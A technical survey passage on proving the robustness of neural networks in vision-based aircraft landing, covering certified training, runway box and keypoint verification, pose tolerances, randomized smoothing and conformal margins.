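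### Training a detector to be provable

Certified training builds the proof into the training. Where adversarial training uses the worst image that an attack can find, certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over all the permitted images:

$$\min_\theta \; (1-\kappa)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \kappa\,\overline{L}_\theta(x,\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, $\overline{L}$, is the highest loss consistent with the output ranges that IBP computes for budget ε, and κ sets the balance between them. IBP is the usual choice because passing the lower and upper ends of each range through the network takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass. For a box detector, the second term could include the worst-case IoU, and Cohen and colleagues suggest using their exact bound for this because it takes so little computation.

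IBP certified none of the Reykjavík boxes because that network had not been trained to keep its ranges narrow. Training with IBP adds a penalty for wide ranges. Suppose a neuron subtracts one pixel from its neighbour with weights of 3 and −3. If each pixel can change by 0.01, IBP bounds the change in the neuron's value at (3 + 3) × 0.01 = 0.06 in either direction. For a neuron that averages the two pixels, the bound is only 0.01. The penalty pushes the network toward the second kind of neuron, and after enough training even IBP gives useful bounds.

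The same example shows why accuracy falls. A network finds edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels, and a distant runway is little more than a few faint edges. Penalising large differences between weights should therefore reduce accuracy most at long range, where the detector is already least stable.

In *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) applied this approach to runways, training a modified YOLOv2 with IBP on 128 × 128 crops of LARD images. They also verified it using IBP without splitting, which is much faster than the branch and bound in *IoUCert*. However, Brückner and colleagues count the detector among "toy models" that lack the structure of a full-size one. As before, a system has to locate the runway roughly before it can make the crops.

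Results from image classification suggest that certified training could help most with pixel noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier from the 2026 verification competition, whose training penalised loose bounds, reached 66.0% certified accuracy. Only 27.8% of the Reykjavík boxes were certified, at about a tenth of that noise budget. However, the class of a thumbnail is easier to certify than the edges of a box a few pixels wide, so the gap overstates what a runway detector would gain.

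### From overlap to a usable crop

All these proofs use an IoU threshold of 0.5, a convention from photo benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues do not settle which threshold a landing system needs, or at what distance the detector should be stable. The answer depends on how the next stage uses the box.

If Daedalean's threefold enlargement of the box before cropping refers to side length, 0.5 is the lowest IoU threshold that guarantees the crop contains the whole runway. The worst case is a box that covers only half of the runway, at one end. If the runway spans 0 to 10 and the box spans 5 to 10 with the correct height, the IoU is 0.5 and the crop runs from 0 to 15, just reaching the far end of the runway. A box from 5.5 to 10 has an IoU of 0.45, and its crop starts at 1, so it misses the part of the runway from 0 to 1.

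An IoU below 0.5 doesn't by itself show whether the crop is usable. The counterexample with an IoU of 0.11 could be a harmless sideways shift of 80% of the box's width. But a box shrunk to a third of the runway's width and height also has an IoU of about 0.11, and its crop is no larger than the runway, so any centring error cuts off part of the runway.

A direct requirement is that the crop must contain the runway. The horizontal part of this is

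$$2z_0 - z_2 \le g_0 \qquad\qquad 2z_2 - z_0 \ge g_2$$

where $g_0$ and $g_2$ are the true left and right edges. For a network that outputs corner coordinates, these conditions are linear, so an ordinary verifier can check them without any bound on IoU. They also need a limit on the size of the box, since a box around the entire image would satisfy them. With a perfect box, the runway fills a third of the 128-pixel crop, or about 43 pixels. With a box twice as wide and high, it fills only 21, and the second network has less detail from which to measure the runway's sides.

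Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 for runway detection and used conformal prediction to give the boxes a statistical guarantee (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*). Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out images to provide a guarantee at a risk level the user chooses. For a box, this usually means adding a margin wide enough to contain the true object at the chosen rate. The method works with larger and newer detectors than a verifier can handle, but its guarantee holds on average for images like the held-out ones and does not protect a particular frame against the worst change within a set limit.

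A system-level requirement would set the largest acceptable position error at each distance from the runway and the longest time the system may go without a valid position. The error limit determines how accurately the second network must measure the runway, and so how large and well centred the runway must be in the crop. The time limit determines how many consecutive frames the detector may miss, since the tracker and the Kalman filter can bridge a short gap. A single bad frame would then matter less than a run of them, and a per-image certificate at an IoU of 0.5 would be stricter than necessary. The certificate would still be too weak in another respect, because the second network can measure the runway wrongly even from a complete crop. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, the proofs for that network cover far smaller noise budgets than those for the detector.

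## Proofs for runway keypoints and the pose computed from them

Once the detector supplies a usable crop, a second network finds the runway's corners or other keypoints in it, and a solver computes the aircraft's pose from them. A proof about this stage can bound how far the keypoints move in pixels, or how far the pose moves in metres and degrees. The pose bound is the useful one for guidance, but the keypoint bound is much easier to prove.

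### How a network outputs a keypoint

Some networks output each keypoint's coordinates directly, and a verifier can bound those as it bounds the edges of a box. The networks in the proofs below instead output a heatmap for each keypoint, an image in which each pixel's value expresses how likely the keypoint is to be there.

The simplest way to read a keypoint's position from a heatmap is to take the brightest pixel. Another method, DSNT (differentiable spatial to numerical transform), rescales the heatmap's values to add up to 1 and uses them as weights to average the pixel positions. A small change in the image can affect the two results very differently. Suppose a heatmap has a weight of 0.51 at column 20 and 0.49 at column 60, because two places look like the corner. The brightest pixel is at column 20, while the average is at 39.6, far from both candidates. If an image change moves 0.02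 of the weight from the first place to the second, the brightest pixel jumps to column 60, but the average moves only to 40.4.

### From a corner to a position in metres

The solver knows where each keypoint is on the ground. It searches for the pose from which the camera would see the keypoints where the network found them, which is called the perspective-n-point (PnP) problem. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write it as

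$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_k \big\|\hat y_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta)\big\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

Here β is the pose, $\hat y_k$ is the image position the network predicts for keypoint $k$, $\xi_k$ is the keypoint's known position on the ground, and proj computes where that point would appear from pose β. Keypoints with larger uncertainty $\Sigma_k$ count for less. Four corners give eight image coordinates for the pose's six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation.

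A simplified version with only the two near corners shows the size of the errors. Take again the aircraft 3,000 m short of a 45 m wide runway and 157 m up. Its camera has a focal length $f$ of 887 pixels, so the near end of the runway, of width $W$, appears

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z} = \frac{887 \times 45}{3000} \approx 13.3 \text{ pixels}$$

wide at distance $Z$. Now move one corner outward by one pixel:

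- **Distance:** the runway appears 14.3 pixels wide, which gives a distance of 2,790 m, 210 m too short.
- **Height:** the near end is about 46 pixels below the horizon. At 2,790 m that corresponds to a height of 146 m, 11 m too low.
- **Lateral offset:** the midpoint between the corners moves by half a pixel, or about 1.7 m.

The distance error grows with the square of the distance, so at 1,000 m the same one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by only 24 m. A solver that also uses the far corners and runway markings will usually do better, because a single misplaced corner is inconsistent with the other points.

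### A Boeing network with 16 keypoints

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) analyses a Boeing prototype for landing that finds 16 points on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. Software shrinks each camera image from 4000 × 3096 pixels to 112 × 112 and converts it to greyscale. The network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks an image layer by layer and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. It has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements.

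The specification is that no keypoint moves at all:

$$\mathrm{key}_i\big(f(x')\big) = \mathrm{key}_i\big(f(x)\big) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 16$$

Since each keypoint is the brightest pixel of its heatmap, this amounts to 16 classification problems with 12,544 classes each.

The team extended Venus, the verifier used for Boeing's taxiing classifier, to handle the shortcuts. To save time, Venus first computed quick, loose bounds to find the ReLUs that could never switch, then computed tighter bounds only for the others. The test used 20 random images with a limit of three hours per query.

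| Change | Budget | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise (ℓ∞) | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise (ℓ∞) | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise (ℓ∞) | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest brightness change is about 13 grey levels, and 16 of the 20 images withstood it. The largest proved noise budget is a few millionths of a grey level, too little for a camera to record. The next budget tested was five orders of magnitude larger, so the real limit could be much higher than the proved one. But at 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, Venus found counterexamples for eight images.

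The strict specification may explain some of this fragility. If a corner lies on the boundary between two pixels, their heatmap values are almost equal, and a tiny change can reverse which is higher. The specification counts this one-pixel shift as a failure, just like a jump across the image. Kouvaros and colleagues show that their counterexamples often look identical to the original image, but they don't report how much any of them changes the computed pose.

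At this resolution, though, allowing a movement of one pixel would allow a large error in distance. If the 112 pixels span 60 degrees, a runway 45 m wide is only 4.4 pixels wide at 1,000 m. Moving one near corner outward by a pixel would reduce the distance computed from the two near corners from 1,000 m to about 810 m.

Kouvaros and colleagues also tried noise confined to small areas around the keypoints, which they present as a model of scenes that are partly hard to see. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, all the images were robust for areas of size 2 and none for areas of size 64. But a change that small hides very little, so the result doesn't show what happens when rubber deposits or snow cover a marking.

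### Combining the detector and keypoint proofs

The 2024 version of VerifIoU includes a table that combines its detector proofs with the U-Net results. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller budget of the two stages at each certified share:

| Change | Certified share | Detector | Keypoint network | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Noise | 0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
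| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

They call this a "naive combination", and it is not a proof about a complete pipeline, mainly because of the crop. The keypoint proof covers small changes to a fixed input image, but the detector's certificate allows its box to move as long as the IoU stays above 0.5. When the box moves, the crop moves and changes scale, so the second network's pixels can change by far more than 0.00000001. A valid combination would have to prove the keypoint property for every crop the detector could produce.

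The two networks were also never part of one system. The detector takes colour images, while the U-Net takes greyscale ones, and Kouvaros and colleagues describe shrinking the camera image without cropping it first. The separate percentages also don't show how many images pass both stages. If each stage fails on a different 10% of images, only 80% pass both. The figure of 0.00000001 depends heavily on which budgets the Boeing study tested.

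### From a pose tolerance to keypoint tolerances

A designer could start with an acceptable pose error and work out how far the keypoints may move, instead of forbidding all movement. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing do this in three steps.

1. **Approximate the solver by a linear map.** Near the correct solution, small keypoint errors δv change the pose by roughly $\delta\xi = M\,\delta v$. Limits on the pose error then become linear limits on the keypoint errors taken together.
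2. **Give every keypoint its own tolerance.** Ordinary verifiers can't handle limits that link several keypoints. The software therefore looks for the largest set of separate tolerances that keeps the pose within its limits even if all the errors add up in the worst way.
3. **Turn each tolerance into a class.** If a keypoint may move by one pixel in each direction, average pooling merges its heatmap into blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, with one block centred on the true position. The verifier then only has to prove that this block keeps the highest average.

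One weak point in the guarantee is that the third step assumes each heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak. Luo and colleagues' statistical tests on 7,000 clean and altered images support this assumption but don't prove it for every image in a verified set.

The linear map is also inexact. When the two near corners from the earlier example are 1,000 m away, the runway is 39.9 pixels wide and each pixel of width corresponds to about 25 m of distance. With a distance tolerance of 50 m, the linear map allows each corner to move by one pixel. If both move inward by that much, the runway is 37.9 pixels wide and the computed distance is 1,053 m, just outside the tolerance. Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens by moving every keypoint to the edge of its tolerance in random directions. The samples stayed within the limits 99.9% of the time at their standard pose tolerance and 98.8%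 of the time at twice that tolerance. Shrinking the keypoint tolerances by a safety factor brings the figure closer to 100%, but fewer images then pass.

The test object was a parked airliner seen from above, with 23 keypoints on its body. The standard tolerance was 10° of rotation about each axis and 4 m, 4 m and 20 m of position error along the three axes. The network was small, with 64 × 64 inputs and about 657,000 parameters, and was tested against brightness changes of up to two grey levels. The verifier proved that the pose error stayed within the standard tolerance for 56.0% of the images, taking an average of 223 seconds per image. At one and a half times the tolerance, it proved this for 88.5% of the images, in 65 seconds each. The looser requirement is faster to verify because it leaves fewer, larger blocks to compare.

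The method also handled ResNet-18, with 12 million parameters and 256 × 256 colour inputs. The changes were small squares of random pixels, and the tolerance was again one and a half times the standard. The verifier proved 93.5% of cases when the squares were away from the aircraft, taking about five minutes each, and 94.0% when they were over keypoints, taking about 26 minutes each.

Those squares did not vary freely. For each image, the team made four altered versions and verified every possible blend of the five:

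$$x' = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

This leaves only a few uncertain numbers, which helps with such a large network. A blend describes a brightness range well. It can describe an object that fades in at a fixed place, but not one that moves. Luo and colleagues also exclude changes of viewpoint, which would alter the correct pose as well as the image.

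### Errors that move together

Separate tolerances reject many safe cases. In the example at 1,000 m, suppose that other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, and that guidance tolerates a distance error of 50 m and a lateral error of 4.5 m. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the sideways movements of the left and right corners in pixels, positive to the right. The distance depends on their difference and the lateral offset on their average:

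$$|\delta_2 - \delta_1| \le 2 \qquad\qquad \left|\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}\right| \le 4$$

| Left corner | Right corner | Distance error (linear) | Lateral error | Allowed by the joint limits | Allowed by separate limits of 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 50 m | 0 m | Yes | Yes |
| +3 | +3 | 0 m | 3.4 m | Yes | No |
| −2 | +2 | 100 m | 0 m | No | No |

When both corners move three pixels to the right, the runway keeps its apparent width and the pose stays within tolerance. Separate limits on each corner can't allow this, because limits of three pixels would also let the corners move three pixels in opposite directions, which would put the pose outside tolerance. On a plot of $\delta_1$ against $\delta_2$, the joint limits enclose 32 square pixels and the separate limits enclose 4.

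The loss is far greater with more keypoints. Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within their standard tolerance and computed the keypoint movements that would produce them. Only about 3 in 100,000 of these sets of movements satisfied all the separate limits.

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) keep the joint limits. Their method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the permitted images. An optimisation program then searches that set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels together break a joint limit. If there are none, the image is certified. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps the network can never produce.

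With 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels, the program starts with about 94,000 yes-or-no variables. The software removes every pixel whose highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of a pixel in an acceptable position. About 50 variables remain on average when the changes don't touch the aircraft.

The test used the same airliner images and small network as the 2024 study. These are the results for brightness changes of up to two grey levels, as shares of the images on which the clean prediction was already acceptable:

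| Rotation tolerance | Position tolerance | Acceptable clean images | Separate limits | Joint limits | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 | 54.5% (58 s) | 99.0% (66 s) | 100% |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 0% (65 s) | 100% (68 s) | 100% |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 0% (76 s) | 63.7% (66 s) | 100% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 0% (78 s) | 7.2% (72 s) | 88.6% |

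The joint limits make proofs possible at tolerances where the older method proves nothing, and they take about the same computing time. But at the tightest tolerance, fewer than half of the 200 clean images were acceptable, and the verifier proved only seven of them.

The last column comes from 100 random samples per image. Because a brightness change has only one parameter, these samples cover its range fairly densely. The gap between 63.7% and 100% is therefore probably due mostly to loose bounds, not to counterexamples the sampling missed.

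Cases with objects placed over the airliner were harder to prove. With blends of four such images, the joint method proved 51.6% of cases at the standard tolerance, and the separate method proved 31.0%. The joint method also took longer, 231 seconds against 66, because many more pixels could still be keypoint positions.

The joint method no longer assumes symmetrical peaks, but it still depends on the linear map, perhaps even more than before. The 23 keypoints have 46 coordinates and the pose has six, so under the linear map the keypoints can move in 40 independent directions without changing the pose. The joint limits therefore allow large movements in those directions, and a linear approximation is least reliable for large movements. The 99.9% figure from 2024 applies only to the small region inside the separate limits. Luo and Liu prove that the keypoint errors stay within the joint region,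 which does not quite prove that the pose stays within its tolerance.

### Choosing a property to prove

| Property | What it guarantees for guidance | Difficulty of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| No keypoint moves | The solver returns exactly the same pose as for the clean image | A standard classification query, but a swap between two neighbouring pixels breaks it |
| Each keypoint stays within its own tolerance | The pose error stays within a limit, if the linear map is accurate enough | Ordinary verifiers can check it, but it rejects nearly all safe combinations of errors |
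| All keypoints stay within a joint region | The same limit, with more reliance on the linear map | Needs an additional optimisation program, and loose bounds still prevent proofs at tight tolerances |
| The pose error stays within a limit | A direct limit in metres and degrees | The verifier would also have to bound the solver, which is itself an optimisation |

For landing, the joint region looks like the best of these compromises, but none of these studies tested it on a runway. The Boeing U-Net is the only runway network among them, and its proofs don't involve distances in metres. The airliner proofs do start from distances in metres, but the object in the image is an aircraft, and none of them includes independent noise on every pixel. A runway's shape is also less convenient than that of an airliner seen from above, because from far away its corners lie close together in the image,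 so a small change in their spacing means a large change in distance.

In aviation, the alert limit is the largest pose error that an operation can tolerate. During flight, the system computes a protection level, an upper bound on its current error that holds with a specified probability even if the system has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. Bruvik and colleagues adapt this method from satellite navigation to runway keypoints.

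A robustness certificate can't replace a protection level, because it doesn't cover errors on the unaltered image, but it could help with one weakness of fault detection. The detector checks the residual, which is the mismatch between the keypoints the network found and those the computed pose predicts. One misplaced corner usually increases the residual. But if all the keypoints move exactly as they would for an aircraft 200 m closer, the solver returns that false pose, the residual doesn't increase, and the detector raises no alarm.

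Bruvik and colleagues handle such errors with a fixed list of fault hypotheses, each with its own probability, because the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on the faults. A hypothesis that one keypoint is wrong does not cover a change in lighting that shifts all the keypoints at once. Joint limits on the keypoints do restrict this kind of error, because they constrain exactly the combined movements that change the pose.

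## Statistical certificates from repeated noisy inference

A deterministic verifier has to track every neuron, which limits it to small networks. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO detector with 640 × 640 colour images. Statistical methods run the finished network many times instead of analysing its layers, so a larger network only increases the running time.

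### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by running the network on many noisy copies of it and outputting the most frequent class. Each copy has fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies get class A, and an attacker then shifts the image by ε in the ℓ2 norm. The shift does the most damage if the boundary of class A is a flat plane at right angles to it. The image is then $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the boundary, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The new share $p'$ can therefore be no lower than

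$$p' \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as $\varepsilon < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If σ is 0.25 and the network assigns class A to 97.7% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is about 0.5.

Only the estimate of $p$ is statistical, because it comes from a finite number of runs. At the chosen confidence level, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including the worst one, but it applies to the vote and not to the original network.

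### From votes to box coordinates

Box coordinates are continuous, so a majority vote does not work for them, and averaging them gives a very weak bound. If a coordinate can range from 0 to 1,000 and its average is 500, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 159 and 841 when the input shifts by ε = σ. *Detection as Regression*, from the University of Maryland, introduced median smoothing to solve this problem.

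The bound follows from the inequality above. Let $t$ be the value that a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs fall at or below. After the shift, the share at or below $t$ is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big) = \Phi(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At least half the new outputs are at or below $t$, so the new median cannot exceed $t$. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit, so the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs on the original image.

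For ε = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a runway are columns 98 and 103, no change of size σ can move the median outside that range. The worst-case IoU can then be calculated from the ranges for all four coordinates, as in the deterministic box proofs.

A detector outputs a list of boxes whose length and order can differ between noisy copies of an image. The Maryland team sorted the boxes by position and grouped them by class and image region to compare the same object across copies. A missing box counts as an infinite coordinate. The team also put a denoising network in front of the detector.

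### The original experiments

The team tested three trained detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO benchmark, with σ = 0.25, an ℓ2 budget of 0.36 and 2,000 runs per image. The scores are average precision at an IoU of 0.5, in percent.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed, clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

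Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's clean score by a third, and the certified score was close to zero. Without the denoiser, the scores were much lower, at 9.5 on clean images and 0.4 certified. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, whereas the perturbation budget, spread evenly over a 640 × 480 colour photograph, changes each value by only a tenth of a grey level.

The certified score may be far below the true robustness. An attack within the budget lowered the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, so the team concluded that their bound was probably loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might do more damage.

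A runway detector would avoid some of the difficulty, because an image with one runway and one class leaves little to sort. At this ratio of budget to noise, it would still have to find the runway in at least 92.5% of the noisy copies, or the upper percentile would be infinite.

### The number of runs

At 30 frames a second, 2,000 runs per frame means 60,000 runs a second. Even at Daedalean's six frames a second, it means 12,000.

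Some of these runs are avoidable. The largest of $n$ outputs is a valid upper limit unless all $n$ happen to fall below the required percentile $q$, which has probability $q^n$. Setting this to 0.00001, the error rate that the Maryland team allowed for each limit, gives the smallest possible number of runs:

| ε/σ | Percentiles | Minimum runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9 and 69.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 67 |
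| 1.44 (the original experiments) | 7.5 and 92.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 501 |
| 3 | 0.1 and 99.9 | about 8,500 |

The original experiments could have produced valid certificates with 148 runs per frame, or about 890 runs a second for a camera taking six frames a second. But the limits would be the most extreme of the 148 outputs, so a single missed detection would void the certificate. With 2,000 runs, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th output in ascending order, so the certificate can tolerate about 100 misses. Neither number of runs is enough to certify high ratios. Liu and colleagues estimate that a ratio of 6 would take 3.9 billion runs.

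The small chance of error in each limit also adds up over a flight. Eight limits per box and 720 frames make 5,760 limits per approach, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 5.8%. In addition, the certificate covers the exact median, but the flight computer would have only an estimate of it.

### Noise and image size

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, so the noise needed to cover a change of one grey level in every pixel value grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The table assumes a classifier that correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies.

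| Colour image | ℓ2 norm of one grey level everywhere | Noise needed (σ), in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.22 | 24 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.87 | 95 |
| 640 × 640 | 4.3 | 480 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 7.0 | 760 |
| 2448 × 2648 | 17 | 1,900 |

The noise in the last three rows is very large compared with the full range of 255 grey levels, but it is somewhat less harmful than this comparison suggests, because a sharper image also shows the runway with more pixels. Doubling the resolution doubles the noise but quadruples the number of runway pixels, and averaging over four times as many pixels halves the noise again. The effect of the noise therefore depends on the share of the frame that the runway fills.

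That share is tiny at long range. In the earlier example of an aircraft 3,000 m short of the runway, the runway covers about 230 pixels of a 1024 × 1024 frame, or 690 colour values. Averaging them reduces the noise from 760 grey levels to about 29. If the runway is 30 grey levels brighter than the grass, the remaining noise is about as strong as the signal, even if the detector is given the runway's location. For an intruder covering ten pixels, averaging leaves about 140 grey levels of noise.

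Cropping greatly reduces the noise that smoothing requires. If the detector's box is tripled in width and height before cropping, the crop is about 40 × 69 pixels and the required noise falls to 39 grey levels, of which 1.5 remain after averaging over the runway. Smoothing therefore suits the second network better than the detector. However, it would certify only a fixed crop, and each corner depends on only a few pixels, so averaging would leave most of the noise there.

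### Limits for per-pixel certificates

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who proved the certified radius for Gaussian noise in 2019, asked whether other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees for other norms. Two papers from 2020 reported discouraging results for the ℓ∞ norm.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Their proof uses a classifier that sums all $d$ pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. If the noise in each value has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but an attacker who changes every value by $\varepsilon$ moves the sum by $\varepsilon d$. The attack succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, so no certificate that must hold for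 every classifier can exceed that order of size. Uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$ lowers the largest radius further, to below $2b/d$. For a 128 × 128 colour crop with $b$ equal to the full brightness range, this limit is about a hundredth of a grey level.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the result to any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. The noise variance has to grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that certifying an $\ell_2$ radius and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best that smoothing can do. They describe several training methods that can raise the share of correct votes, but better training does not change this scaling.

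Both results apply only to certificates based solely on the class probabilities at the image itself, so certificates that use more information could avoid these limits. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) also estimated the gradient of those probabilities, which rules out many of the worst-case classifiers and so enlarges the certified region. In principle, using all the higher derivatives would give the exact region. In practice, the team used only the first, and they reported ℓ∞ gains on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32.

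*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically insignificant features of the data. This is risky for landing because the projection could remove a distant runway that fills 0.02% of the frame.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from an upper limit on ℓ2 certificates that contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For Gaussian noise, the limit is about 5σ at any image size, because the factor is multiplied by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and this radius grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

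### Probabilistic verification of a full YOLO detector

Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and ask the weaker question of how often it stops detecting an object when the image changes at random within the budget. Their method has three steps.

1. Run the network on 35,000 randomly altered images and estimate a range for each of its outputs.
2. Use an optimisation program to check whether non-maximum suppression would keep a correct box for every combination of outputs in those ranges. This takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.
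3. If the program finds a bad combination, use another 2,000 runs to estimate how close the network's real outputs come to it, remove the unreachable region around it and check again.

The 37,000 runs show with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random changes make the object disappear. The team applied this method to eight full-size YOLO models, using 100 COCO photographs with more than 520 objects and ℓ∞ budgets of one and two grey levels. To check the results, they drew a million new random changes per object. Depending on the model and budget, 98.6% to 100% of the objects that had passed were robust to these changes.

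Such a certificate is not sound in the sense verification researchers use, which requires that a method never certify a property that has a counterexample. Here, up to 2% of the changes may be counterexamples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not deterministic and depends on an assumed distribution of changes.

The difference between random and worst-case changes is large in high dimensions. If a network just adds up the 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image, an attacker who raises every value by the full budget moves the sum 1,920 times as far as a typical uniform random change does, so 37,000 random samples would never come close to the worst case. The paper's figures are consistent with this. For boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the certified minimum differed from the lowest IoU that PGD found by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. Liu and colleagues use this gap to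 show that their bounds are tighter than those of an older sampling method. But since about 70% of the objects had passed in a typical case, most of the gap probably comes from attacks that pushed the IoU well below the certified minimum.

The method also performed similarly to or slightly better than median smoothing on 50 photographs. The noise was only a third or two thirds of a grey level. At the lower setting and a ratio of 3, median smoothing certifies an ℓ2 change equal to one grey level in a single colour value, so the comparison provides little evidence about attacks.

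The method suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, and Liu and colleagues tested it with Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise on ten photographs. They also used LARD, but only with the small six-layer runway network from the deterministic box proofs. In that experiment they replaced the sampling with formal verification, and their refinement step raised the guaranteed IoU.

### Conformal margins for runway boxes

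Zouzou and colleagues set their conformal margins from the detector's errors on unaltered calibration images. On LARD, they aimed for at least 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway. For each side of the box, the software finds a margin that would have been enough for 92.5% of the calibration images. Each side then fails at most 7.5% of the time, so the box as a whole fails at most 30% of the time.

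The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. The team also scored the detectors with a stricter version of mAP, which counts a box only if its IoU is at least 0.5 and it contains the entire runway. The original YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 scored 0.8 and 1.3 out of 100, while the enlarged boxes scored 53 to 57. The original detectors were accurate by ordinary mAP, scoring about 97 and 98, but their boxes nearly always cut off a small part of the runway.

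A fixed pixel margin suits large boxes better than small ones. Adding 9 pixels on every side of a perfect 20 × 20 box lowers its IoU to 0.28. This may be why fixed margins reduced YOLOv5's ordinary mAP from 96.9 to 92.7, while margins proportional to box size reduced it only to 96.2.

A target of 70% is far too low for landing, and a stricter one needs more data. Even with all 2,315 test images used for calibration, this method could not guarantee a failure rate below about 0.17%. The threefold enlargement in Daedalean's pipeline is much larger than the conformal one, which makes boxes only 11% to 16% larger in each direction on average. Conformal calibration could still be useful in that pipeline to measure the failure rate of whatever enlargement the designers choose.

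Because the guarantee holds only on average, the failures could all involve distant runways or a single airport. Successive frames of an approach are also very similar, so a failure in one makes a failure in the next more likely. Zouzou and colleagues point to variants that use Lipschitz-constrained networks to maintain coverage under bounded attacks.

### Corner uncertainty and integrity monitoring

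A margin based on past errors is the same for a clear frame and a murky one. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to output a standard deviation along with each corner coordinate. The training loss rises with both the predicted deviation and the size of the error relative to it, so it is lowest when the deviations match the actual errors.

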